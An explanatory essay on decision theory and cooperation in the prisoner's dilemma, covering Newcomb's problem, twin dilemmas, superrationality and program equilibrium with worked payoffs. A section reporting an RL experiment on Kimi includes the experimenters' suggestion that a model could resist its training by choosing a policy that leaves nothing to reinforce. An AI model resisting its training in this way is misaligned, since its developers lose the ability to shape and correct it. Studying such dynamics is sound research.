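# Does source-code cooperation require a non-causal decision theory?

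## The prisoner's dilemma and three theories of rational choice

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker named the game and added the version with prison sentences, in which a prosecutor tempts two accomplices in separate cells to confess.

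Players who expect to meet again can punish a defection in a later round. In a one-shot game they can't, but there are two quite different arguments that self-interested players can still cooperate. In the first, a player faces an exact copy of herself. The copy reasons as she does, so she should expect it to make the same choice. In the second, each player submits a computer program that reads the opponent's program before it acts. The copy argument conflicts with causal decision theory, the widely held view that a choice should be judged by its effects. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, lists as a common mistake in the field the belief that the program argument also conflicts with causal decision theory.

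### The game in numbers

All later calculations use the same payoffs. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the opponent's.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Any four payoffs ranked in the same order as 3 > 2 > 0 > −1 would give a prisoner's dilemma, but these make the arithmetic easy. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. The gain is 1 either way, so a player doesn't need to predict the opponent's choice. If p is the probability that the opponent cooperates, the expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 for cooperating and 3p for defecting. Soares (2014), in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, does the same calculation for a version in which two people may trade tokens for dollars, and finds that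 keeping the token is better by $100 at every p.

An option strictly dominates another if it gives a better result in every possible state of the world. Here defecting strictly dominates cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can switch and go from 2 to 3. If one player cooperates and the other defects, that isn't an equilibrium either, because the cooperator can switch and go from −1 to 0. The only remaining combination, mutual defection, is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone goes from 0 to −1.

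The payoffs are meant to include everything a player cares about, so kindness is not a further reason to cooperate. A player who cares what happens to the opponent has different payoffs, and may not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Dominance reasoning is known to go wrong in some cases where the states depend on the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. Suppose passing is worth 10 and the effort of studying is worth −1. Not studying is then better by 1 in each state, just as defecting is better whatever the other player does. But if studying raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected value of studying is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and that of not studying is only 3. The student's mistake was to treat passing and failing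 as independent of whether he studies. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this a general requirement in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*: the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts.

"Independent" can mean causally independent or evidentially independent, and the theories disagree about which sense matters. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that result is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but does not affect how it lands. The two tosses are causally independent but evidentially dependent. Likewise, if an opponent thinks exactly as the player does, the player's choice is evidence of what the opponent will choose but does not cause it.

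### Three ways to value an option

On all three theories, a rational agent maximizes expected utility, a probability-weighted average of how good the possible outcomes are. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses probabilities conditional on the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

The sum runs over the possible states S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A. In effect, the agent rates each act by how good the news would be if she learned she had done it, and picks the act with the highest rating.

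Causal decision theory (CDT) comes in several versions, which agree in ordinary cases. David Lewis's, from 1981, is the simplest to write down:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She can't influence which K is true, so each K has the same probability whichever act she considers. For two players in separate rooms, only two hypotheses matter: the opponent cooperates whatever the agent does, or the opponent defects whatever the agent does. If the first has probability p, the formula gives 3p − 1 for cooperating and 3p for defecting, the same results as before.

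Functional decision theory (FDT) is much newer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from the thought that an agent who decides is carrying out a procedure, and that the same procedure may be running elsewhere. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. If an agent's decision procedure is like the sum, then her choice and an accurate prediction of it are like the two displays. So she should choose as if she were setting the procedure's output everywhere at once:

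choose the a that maximizes E[ V | do(output of my decision procedure = a) ]

V is the value of the outcome. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and stands for an intervention, which means setting one variable by hand, recomputing everything downstream of it, and leaving everything else alone. Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT in the same notation, with the intervention on the agent's physical act. The two theories therefore differ in which variable is set by hand, and so in what counts as downstream.

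### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for telling the theories apart is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before she chooses, a predictor forecasts her choice and puts the million in the opaque box only if the forecast is that she will take that box alone. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares work through, the predictor is right 99% of the time. Dollars count as utility here, and p is the agent's probability, before she weighs her options, that the opaque box is full.

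| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **EDT** | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | One box |
| **CDT** | 1,000,000p | 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000 | Both |
| **FDT** | 990,000 | 11,000 | One box |

Under EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, so the probability of a full box is 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. Under CDT, the probability is the same for either choice because the contents are already fixed, and taking the second box adds $1,000 whether or not the first is full. FDT gives the same probabilities as EDT, but for a different reason. The predictor used an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure, so a different output from the procedure would have meant a different prediction.

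Followers of CDT therefore tend to find the opaque box empty. They usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that those who took one box and got rich would have had $1,000 more if they had taken both. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin is a Newcomb problem for each player, so a person's view about the boxes will tend to carry over to the dilemma.

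EDT and FDT give the same numbers here, but they disagree in a hypothetical case where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Standard EDT advises against smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT both allow it, because the choice does not affect the lesion and the lesion does not contain a model of the chooser.

FDT is also less well established than the other two theories. To use its formula, an agent needs a graph of what depends on the output of her decision procedure, including logical, non-causal dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to construct such a graph. Schwarz refereed their article for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), in which he argues that the theory is wrong.

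The most useful result for source-code cooperation in Yudkowsky and Soares's article is a condition under which the theories agree. All three formulas return the same numbers if the agent's act is correlated with other things only because it causes them, setting aside the decision procedure that produces the act. A case of cooperation that meets this condition can't be evidence for one theory over another.

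### Choosing an action and choosing what will act

So far the players have chosen between two actions. They might instead choose something that later determines their action, and the theories' recommendations can differ for that choice.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent hears about the game a day early, before the predictor has done anything, and can bind herself to take one box. Schwarz explains that binding turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making another decision. The predictor will examine an agent who is bound to take one box, and will very probably fill the opaque box as a result. If the predictor is also 99% accurate about bound agents, binding is worth $990,000. Without it, a follower of CDT knows that she will take both boxes tomorrow, which is worth $11,000. These figures match the EDT row of the table, but here every step is causal,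 because the binding comes first and affects the prediction. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to be bound. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself at this point should do so, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a CDT agent would gladly accept the offer.

Her view of the boxes hasn't changed. If the binding failed and she were free to choose tomorrow, she would take both. But she is now making a different choice at a different time.

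The program game gives the prisoner's dilemma a counterpart to this early choice. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), based it on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each player submits a program without seeing the other's. A computer then runs each program with the text of the other as input. Each program returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the players receive the payoffs in the table above. Tennenholtz ensures that the programs finish running by allowing only a simple language without loops. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

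Two of the available programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. If these were the only programs, the program game would be equivalent to the prisoner's dilemma. It differs because other programs respond to their opponent's source code, such as one that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Against a program like that, a programmer's submission can change what the opponent's program does, but not which program the opponent submitted.

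Researchers still study program games. In AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld discusses programs that simulate one another and how robust their equilibria are. A program game is an ordinary game in which players choose programs instead of moves, and according to Schwarz's textbook, games in general do not call for a new decision theory. Each player maximizes expected utility. The dispute is over which kind of expected utility a programmer needs to maximize to arrive at a cooperative program.

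The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma explains why it matters that the players choose programs rather than intentions. A player may sincerely intend to cooperate if the other does, and the other may even see the intention, but there is no obvious reason to expect her to carry it out once she would do better by ignoring it. The philosopher Peter Danielson instead treats the conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player. On that view, the question of whether she will follow through doesn't arise, because no one separate from the algorithm could reconsider.

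### What "require" could mean

To say that source-code cooperation requires a non-causal decision theory is to make one of at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

The strongest claim is that two programmers who both follow causal decision theory (CDT) could never submit programs that cooperate with each other. A single counterexample would refute this, and DiGiovanni thinks counterexamples are easy to find. He grants that a CDT agent will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if its only options are to cooperate or defect unconditionally. But an agent who can submit a conditional program has more options, and since the programs read each other by ordinary causal means, he sees no need for a theory other than CDT.

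Someone could accept this and still say that the cooperation is unjustified by causal standards, since programmers might submit cooperative programs out of habit or by mistake. That claim is ambiguous, because it could be about submitting the program or about the cooperative move the program then makes. Causal theorists already make a similar distinction in Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box. A causal theorist could likewise approve of submitting a program that cooperates, but add that cooperating, considered as a choice made when the opponent's move is already settled, lowers the payoff by 1.

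The most modest claim is that causal reasoners can cooperate, and with good reason, but only under conditions that followers of EDT or FDT could sometimes do without. The programs must be readable, and they must be binding, so that nobody gets a second choice. Each programmer must submit before the other's program has acted, and must think it likely enough that the opponent's program will respond to what it reads. Yudkowsky and Soares would emphasize these conditions, since they regard precommitment as burdensome and dependent on foresight, and count it in FDT's favor that its followers simply act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act. DiGiovanni answers that CDT itself can recommend committing in advance, so a causal reasoner who foresees the game loses nothing by following it. A causal reasoner who doesn't foresee the game has no program to submit and can only choose between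 the two bare actions, and she gets 0 against another player like herself.

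## Cooperating with a copy: the twin and superrationality arguments

According to the copy argument, two players who think alike should cooperate and get 2 each, even when their only options are to cooperate or defect. Its several versions differ in how alike the players must be and in what follows from the likeness.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, gives the best-known version, which he first published as a magazine column in June 1983. It goes roughly like this:

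1. The players face the same problem with the same payoffs, and they all know this.
2. Each player decides by reasoning alone, leaving out guilt, loyalty and whim, and relies on the others to do the same.
3. If reasoning settles what to do, it gives everyone the same answer, just as everyone who correctly divides 507 by 13 gets 39.
4. So either all the players will cooperate or all of them will defect.
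5. Each player does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
6. So reasoning tells each player to cooperate.

Hofstadter calls players who reason this way superrational. Each must count on the others to be superrational, and on the others to count on everyone else, and so on without end. He thinks nobody has to work through these steps one by one, because a player who sees that the situation is symmetric grasps them all at once.

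Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a different game that shows how much depends on this mutual reliance. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who held back get nothing. Holding back looks obviously right until a player wonders whether one of the other nineteen might waver. If each of them independently holds back with probability s, then holding back has an expected payoff of $1,000 × s¹⁹, which is more than $100 only if s is above about 0.886. Hofstadter uses the term "reverberant doubt" for what can happen next: a player who notices her own doubt has reason to suspect the same doubt in everyone else, which makes her doubt worse.

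He also checks whether superrational players might do better by randomizing. With the running example's payoffs, if both cooperate with probability q, each expects 2q² − q(1 − q) + 3q(1 − q) = 2q. This is highest when q = 1, so they should cooperate for certain. The same holds for his own payoffs.

A follower of CDT can accept every step through step 5. If the dominance argument for defecting is correct, all the players will find it and defect, so step 4 would still be true. The disputed move is from step 5 to step 6, where a player compares the two uniform outcomes as if she were choosing between them.

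Hofstadter knew that this sounds like a belief in voodoo, and he returned to arithmetic to answer the objection. Suppose a pupil calculates 507 divided by 13 as 49, then finds her mistake and changes the answer to 39. She now expects to find 39 in the other pupils' sealed envelopes, but she doesn't think their contents have changed. Likewise, a player persuaded to cooperate learns something about the other players without influencing them.

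The comparison supports step 4 better than step 6. The pupil has a reason to write 39 that doesn't depend on what the others wrote, and she would never write 49 just because it would be nice if everyone had written it. The superrational player has no such independent reason. She cooperates because of what her cooperating implies about the others, and whether that is a good reason is what CDT and its rivals disagree about.

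### Hofstadter's experiment

Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, writing to ask each for a single choice, C or D, that would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Universal cooperation would have paid each player $57, and universal defection $19. A lone defector would have made $95. Whatever the others did, defecting earned a player at least $19 more than cooperating. Hofstadter told the players to maximize their own money, not to try to beat the others, and not to consult anyone.

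He expected most of them to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15.

Several defectors gave the causal argument in their own words. Sidney Nagel said that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed. Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that the others would think much as he did, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and predicted, fairly accurately, that about a third of the group would cooperate. He then treated that prediction as fixed and defected because defecting paid more.

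The six cooperators were not necessarily superrational either. One had flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it, and Charles Brenner didn't want a magazine to report him as a defector. Hofstadter complained that he was getting C's "for the wrong reasons", and later wished the letter had stressed how rational all the players were. The result is therefore poor evidence about whether the argument is valid, but it does show that premise 2 was false of this group and that a superrational player who trusted them would have lost money.

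### Lewis's argument from replicas

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) assumes much less than perfect reasoners. In his version of the dilemma, each of two prisoners can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Nothing a prisoner does now affects whether he gets the million.

Newcomb's problem differs only in that the million depends on a predictor's forecast. Lewis removes this difference in stages. The forecast doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't influence it. Nobody has to make a forecast, as long as the million depends on some process that could have been used to make one. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of his predicament and seeing what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits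 in a computer, or just another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

The running example's payoffs have the same form. A player gets 1 for defecting and 3 if her opponent cooperates, and subtracting 1 from each total gives 2, 3, −1 and 0.

Lewis concluded that people who would leave the thousand in Newcomb's problem hold the same opinion as people who would cooperate with a like-minded partner. He disagreed with both groups. He thought it rational to defect even if both players are certain they will decide alike, because each would be better off defecting whatever the other does.

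### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares use the dilemma to compare the three theories. In their version, which Heighn quotes in *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, an agent and her twin know that they reason the same way from the same considerations. They choose in separate rooms and can't communicate. The dollar payoffs are the same as Lewis's, so each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. The calculations below use the running payoffs.

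For EDT, let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. (In the previous section's payoff table, p was the probability that the opponent cooperates.) If the agent cooperates, she gets 2 when the choices match and −1 when they don't. If she defects, she gets 0 when they match and 3 when they don't.

EU(cooperate) = 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

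EU(defect) = 0 × p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p

Cooperating is better when 6p > 4, or p > 2/3, so followers of EDT cooperate only with players who are enough like them. At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.7 and defecting 0.3. At p = 0.6, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 1.2, so followers of EDT defect too.

Lewis gives a more general condition, because a match may be more likely after one act than after the other. EDT recommends cooperating when the average of the two match probabilities exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. Here r is 1/3, so the threshold is again 2/3. Suppose an agent is sure that 90% of people cooperate, and that her own choice gives her no further evidence about her opponent. The chance of a match is 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects. The average is 0.5, so EDT gives her no reason to cooperate. In Lewis's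 own case r is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, so EDT and CDT disagree even if the replica is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

According to FDT, the agent chooses the output of her decision procedure, which an exact copy also runs. She gets 2 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect, so she cooperates. If she isn't sure that the opponent is a copy, let q be the probability that it is, and suppose that otherwise its choice doesn't depend on her procedure. Cooperating then lowers her payoff by 1 for certain and raises it by 3 with probability q, so she should cooperate when q > 1/3. EDT gives the same cutoff if opponents who aren't copies choose by tossing a coin, since at q = 1/3 the players' choices match with probability 2/3, which is EDT's threshold for cooperating.

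As in the ordinary dilemma, CDT values cooperating at 3c − 1 and defecting at 3c, where c is the agent's credence that the twin cooperates. She may well revise c as she thinks. If she finds herself leaning toward cooperation, she should expect the same of her twin and raise c. But defecting is still better by 1 for every value of c.

| | Exact copy: cooperate | Exact copy: defect | When it recommends cooperating |
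| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **EDT** | 2 | 0 | If a match is likely enough (p > 2/3) |
| **FDT** | 2 | 0 | If the opponent is likely enough to run the same procedure (q > 1/3) |
| **CDT** | 3c − 1 | 3c | Never |

### Does symmetry take away options?

Some defenders of cooperation think that they don't need a special theory of choice, because the standard assumption that both players are rational is enough. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that a player's replica could have a different hair color or height without changing the case for cooperating, because all that matters is that the two players decide about prisoner's dilemmas in the same way. On this argument, they must do so if both are rational. It is then impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects, so the players need only compare the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 0 for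 mutual defection. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended an argument from symmetry in 1977 and again in 1985, and *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* was still discussing it in 1995.

The game theorist Ken Binmore regards arguments of this kind as a fallacy. He can grant that rational players in a symmetric game will do the same thing, but symmetry restricts which outcomes will occur, not which options a player has. Each player can still cooperate or defect whatever the other does, and to find out what a rational player will do, we have to compare what each option would bring her. That the players match is a result of this comparison, so it can't also be a reason to exclude the outcomes where they differ beforehand. If something did force them to match, a single decision would fix both payoffs and everyone would choose 2 over 0, but that would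 be a different game with only one player.

Schmidt-Petri points out that if both players aim to maximize their payoffs, the symmetry of the game already implies that they will behave alike. Someone who expects rational players to defect can accept this, because players who both defect also behave alike.

Binmore's objection is good against the claim that rationality alone makes the mixed outcomes impossible, but weaker against the EDT calculation, which includes those outcomes. At p = 0.9, the mixed payoffs of 3 and −1 each get a weight of 0.1, and cooperation still has the higher expected payoff. A causal theorist has to object to the weights instead, and argue that the probability of the opponent's cooperating should not vary with the agent's own act. The disagreement with FDT is over what the agent is choosing. All four outcomes are open if she chooses a single act, but only the two matching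 outcomes are open if she chooses the output of a procedure that runs in two places.

José Luis Bermúdez had a related worry, which led him to reject Lewis's claim that the two problems are the same. He argued that a player who is nearly certain of a match no longer treats the mixed outcomes as live possibilities, and so doesn't see herself as being in a prisoner's dilemma. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) replies that this argument is unsound and that Lewis was right. The EDT threshold makes the worry less pressing, because the theories already disagree at p = 0.7, when a mixed outcome is clearly a live possibility.

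### Deterministic software twins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case whose setup rules out the mixed outcomes, whether or not the players are rational. The agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy, move it so far away that no signal could arrive in time, and give both systems exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Unless a computer malfunctions, they will make the same choice as a matter of logic. Carlsmith thinks defecting here is "totally crazy".

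Carlsmith illustrates this with a whiteboard in each room. Whatever the agent writes on its own board also appears on the other, because the copy writes the same thing. The agent could not make the boards differ even for ten million dollars. Yet it is free to write whatever it likes, if an action can be free when earlier events fully determine it, as Carlsmith accepts. He notes that in a deterministic world the future is as fixed as the copy's choice. If an agent can still decide what it will do tomorrow, he sees no reason why it can't decide what its copy does. He calls this acausal control. Leslie (1991) had made much the same point about a person with an exact double in another half of the universe. The person can get a bird killed there just by throwing a stone at the right place here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as real causation for getting things done.

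Carlsmith also objects to CDT's arithmetic. Suppose the agent is initially 99% confident that its copy will defect. With the payoffs from the running example, CDT assigns cooperating a value of 3 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.97. But a deterministic twin that cooperates always gets 2, so the agent should not expect −0.97 if it cooperates.

Causal theorists reply that the figure is meant to show what would happen if the agent cooperated and the rest of the world stayed as it probably is, not to forecast the outcome. A follower of CDT still expects that she and her twin will both defect and that she will get 0, but she denies that this low payoff shows she made a mistake. Her twin was going to defect, so 0 was the best she could get. Twins who cooperate get 2 each, but each could have had 3 by defecting. On this account, the defectors chose well but were in a worse situation than the cooperators, who chose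 badly. Followers of CDT give the same defence when they find an empty box in Newcomb's problem.

This reply is harder to accept in the twin case than in Newcomb's problem, where the causal theorist can blame a predictor who has decided to reward irrational people. Nobody rewards irrationality in the twin case, and the defecting twin is unlucky only in having an opponent who reasons as she does. Still, the reply is consistent, since the cooperating pair do better only because they have different opponents. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should count her twin's choice as part of her luck or as part of what she decides, and the payoffs can't settle that disagreement.

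Carlsmith shows that CDT doesn't recommend cooperating with a twin even if the agent thinks she might be a simulation. Some people have hoped it would, because this uncertainty can matter in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by running a detailed simulation of the agent, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the other agent's box, and she might care about that. But each twin cares only about its own money, so sending the million away causes it no gain, whichever twin it is.

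The case for cooperating weakens as the copies become less exact. Carlsmith thinks it survives small differences, such as one twin wearing a blue hat and the other a red one, if their choices remain strongly correlated. But a light showing one twin that the other has already chosen might make that twin reason differently. He concedes that the sense of control is strongest when the copy would match any choice you made on a whim, and two people who only think alike about prisoner's dilemmas are much less closely matched.

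### Training a language model against its copies

Language models make a version of the dilemma easy to run, because many copies of one model can receive the same prompt. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, describes the results of training the model Kimi K2.6 on such games with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

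They wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot dilemma against another instance of the model with the same prompt. In one, two vendors at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "defect", but Kimi reliably recognized the game. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector got 2, or 10 in some prompts, and the lone cooperator got −1. When a lone defector gets 2, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its copy's by 2. In the running payoffs, it also lowers the player's own by 1 but raises the copy's by 3.

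At each of 70 training steps, Kimi produced groups of 16 responses to a prompt. The training program scored each response by its average payoff against the others in its group, then strengthened or weakened it according to how far that score was above or below the group's average. Suppose 90% of a large group cooperate. A cooperator then averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and a defector averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The group's average is 0.9, so training strengthens the defectors and weakens the cooperators. The same happens in any group that contains both. If all 16 responses make the same choice, they score the same and training changes nothing.

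Kimi's choices changed as this arithmetic predicts. In the sample responses to the vendor prompt, it held its price at the first training step, reasoning that an identical model would do the same. By the last step it slashed the price, because slashing earned more whatever the other vendor did. According to a commenter on the note, the average reward fell from 0.95 to 0.001 during training, which means almost every response was a defection by the end.

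More surprisingly, training also changed Kimi's answers about decision theory. The experimenters asked it 1,000 times for its favorite theory, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT. They also asked it 130 questions about attitudes from DTBench, a set of test questions on decision theory. On 24 of these, its answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it changed the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, and another 7 involved a predictor, as Newcomb's problem does. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterward.

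However, Kimi's new opinion was not very stable. The online forum LessWrong is well known for favoring cooperation between twins. When the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the twin dilemma, Kimi said no in all 20 samples, before and after training.

The experimenters think training rewarded a way of reasoning along with the choice. Responses that argued from dominance tended to defect, while those that argued from the similarity of the copies tended to cooperate. In their view, reinforcing the dominance arguments made causal reasoning more likely, even on abstract questions. They had expected the change in behavior from earlier theory in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, where Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied which policies certain learning algorithms can converge to in such problems. The scoring compares each response with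 others while holding the opponents fixed, which is also how CDT compares acts.

None of this is evidence that CDT is correct, since the scoring would have favored defection whichever decision theory is right. The experimenters also describe their experiment as a demonstration in a very simple setting, and they don't know how large the effect would be in training commercial models.

The copies were not quite twins in Carlsmith's sense either. They had the same weights and prompt, and so the same probability of cooperating, but a language model picks its words partly at random, and each copy did so independently. If Kimi had known that probability exactly, its own choice would have been no further evidence about its copy's, and even EDT would have recommended defecting. If Kimi had instead considered every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, then finding itself cooperating would have raised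 the chance that the copy cooperates to 2/3. At that chance, a follower of EDT would be indifferent under the running payoffs. Under the payoffs Kimi faced, with a temptation of 2, the threshold is 3/4, so a follower of EDT with those beliefs would defect.

The experimenters suggest that a model could have resisted the training by always choosing the policy it would want every copy to follow. If Kimi had done this, it would have cooperated every time in the prompts with a temptation of 2, leaving the training no defections to reinforce. This would not work with a temptation of 4, because the best shared policy then includes some defection, which the training can reinforce. If all copies cooperate with probability x, each has an expected payoff of 3x − 2x², which is highest at x = 0.75.

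Another way would be to remove the independent randomness. A commenter on a post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research notes that one could fix the random numbers so that both twins always make the same choice, and that the twins would then not learn to behave as CDT recommends. A response that cooperates would score 1 against its own twin, and one that defects would score 0.

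## Choosing a program: the causal argument for conditional cooperation

A player who faces her twin learns something about the twin's choice from her own, but she doesn't affect it. In the program game, her choice of program affects what her opponent does, because the opponent's program reads her code before it acts. A follower of CDT therefore has a reason to submit a program that cooperates, if she has suitable beliefs about the opponent's program.

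### CliqueBot

The simplest cooperative program compares the two source codes, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had called the same program MIRROR.

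In Tennenholtz's setting the computer supplies both texts, so a program can compare them in one line. A program that receives only the opponent's text needs a copy of its own to compare it with, which seems to require a text that contains itself. Howard avoids this with a text that consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest of it is that passage in quotation marks, so only an identical text passes. Howard printed a 37-line version in BASIC.

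Tennenholtz gives a short proof that two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one of them submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. So neither player can gain by switching alone. Tennenholtz compares one player's options while holding the other player's program fixed, and he assumes nothing about how the players think or how alike they are.

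### The proof as a causal calculation

The bare dilemma had only two dependency hypotheses: the opponent cooperates whatever the player does, or defects whatever she does. The program game allows others. If the opponent has submitted CliqueBot, then the opponent's program will cooperate if she submits CliqueBot and defect if she submits anything else. Each program the opponent might have submitted gives one such hypothesis, so the value of submitting a program X is

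EU(X) = Σ P(Y) × U(X, Y)

The sum runs over the programs Y that the opponent might have submitted, and U(X, Y) is what she gets when X and Y run against each other. P(Y) is the same for every X, because nothing she submits can change what the opponent submitted. But U(X, Y) depends on how Y responds to X. If she is certain that Y is CliqueBot, submitting CliqueBot is worth 2 and submitting anything else is worth at most 0. This is Tennenholtz's proof written as a CDT calculation.

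The table lists the arrows in a causal graph of each game.

| Cause → effect | Program game | Twin dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player's choice → her own side's action | Yes, through her program | Her choice is the action |
| **Player's choice → opponent's action** | **Yes, the opponent's program reads her code** | **No** |
| Player's choice → opponent's choice | No | No |
| Shared background → both players' choices | Possibly | Yes |

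The twin case lacks the arrow in bold. Setting the player's submission by hand can change the action of the opponent's program, but setting one twin's action by hand does not change the other's.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that shows why this arrow matters when programs see only some information about each other. Suppose each player can always replace her program with another that looks the same to the opponent's program but takes whichever action she likes. Then, if players don't randomize over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

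EDT and FDT give the same values as CDT if the two programmers have nothing in common. EDT would replace P(Y) with P(Y | X), but these are equal when her choice is no evidence about the opponent's. FDT would count other places where her decision procedure is running, but it isn't running anywhere else. (A later section deals with programmers whose choices are correlated.) *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2022) gives this as an advantage of studying the people who design programs. They are "in an ordinary strategic situation", so the analysis avoids the philosophical issues that arise for the agent who acts.

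### Does CliqueBot dominate DefectBot?

Here is what the programmer on the left gets when the only programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CliqueBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 |

CliqueBot weakly dominates DefectBot, since it never does worse and sometimes does better. If c is the programmer's credence that the opponent submitted CliqueBot, CliqueBot's expected payoff is 2c higher than DefectBot's. So a follower of CDT who considers only these three programs should submit CliqueBot if she thinks there is any chance of meeting another CliqueBot. Dominance was the argument for defecting in the bare dilemma, but here it favors a program that sometimes cooperates.

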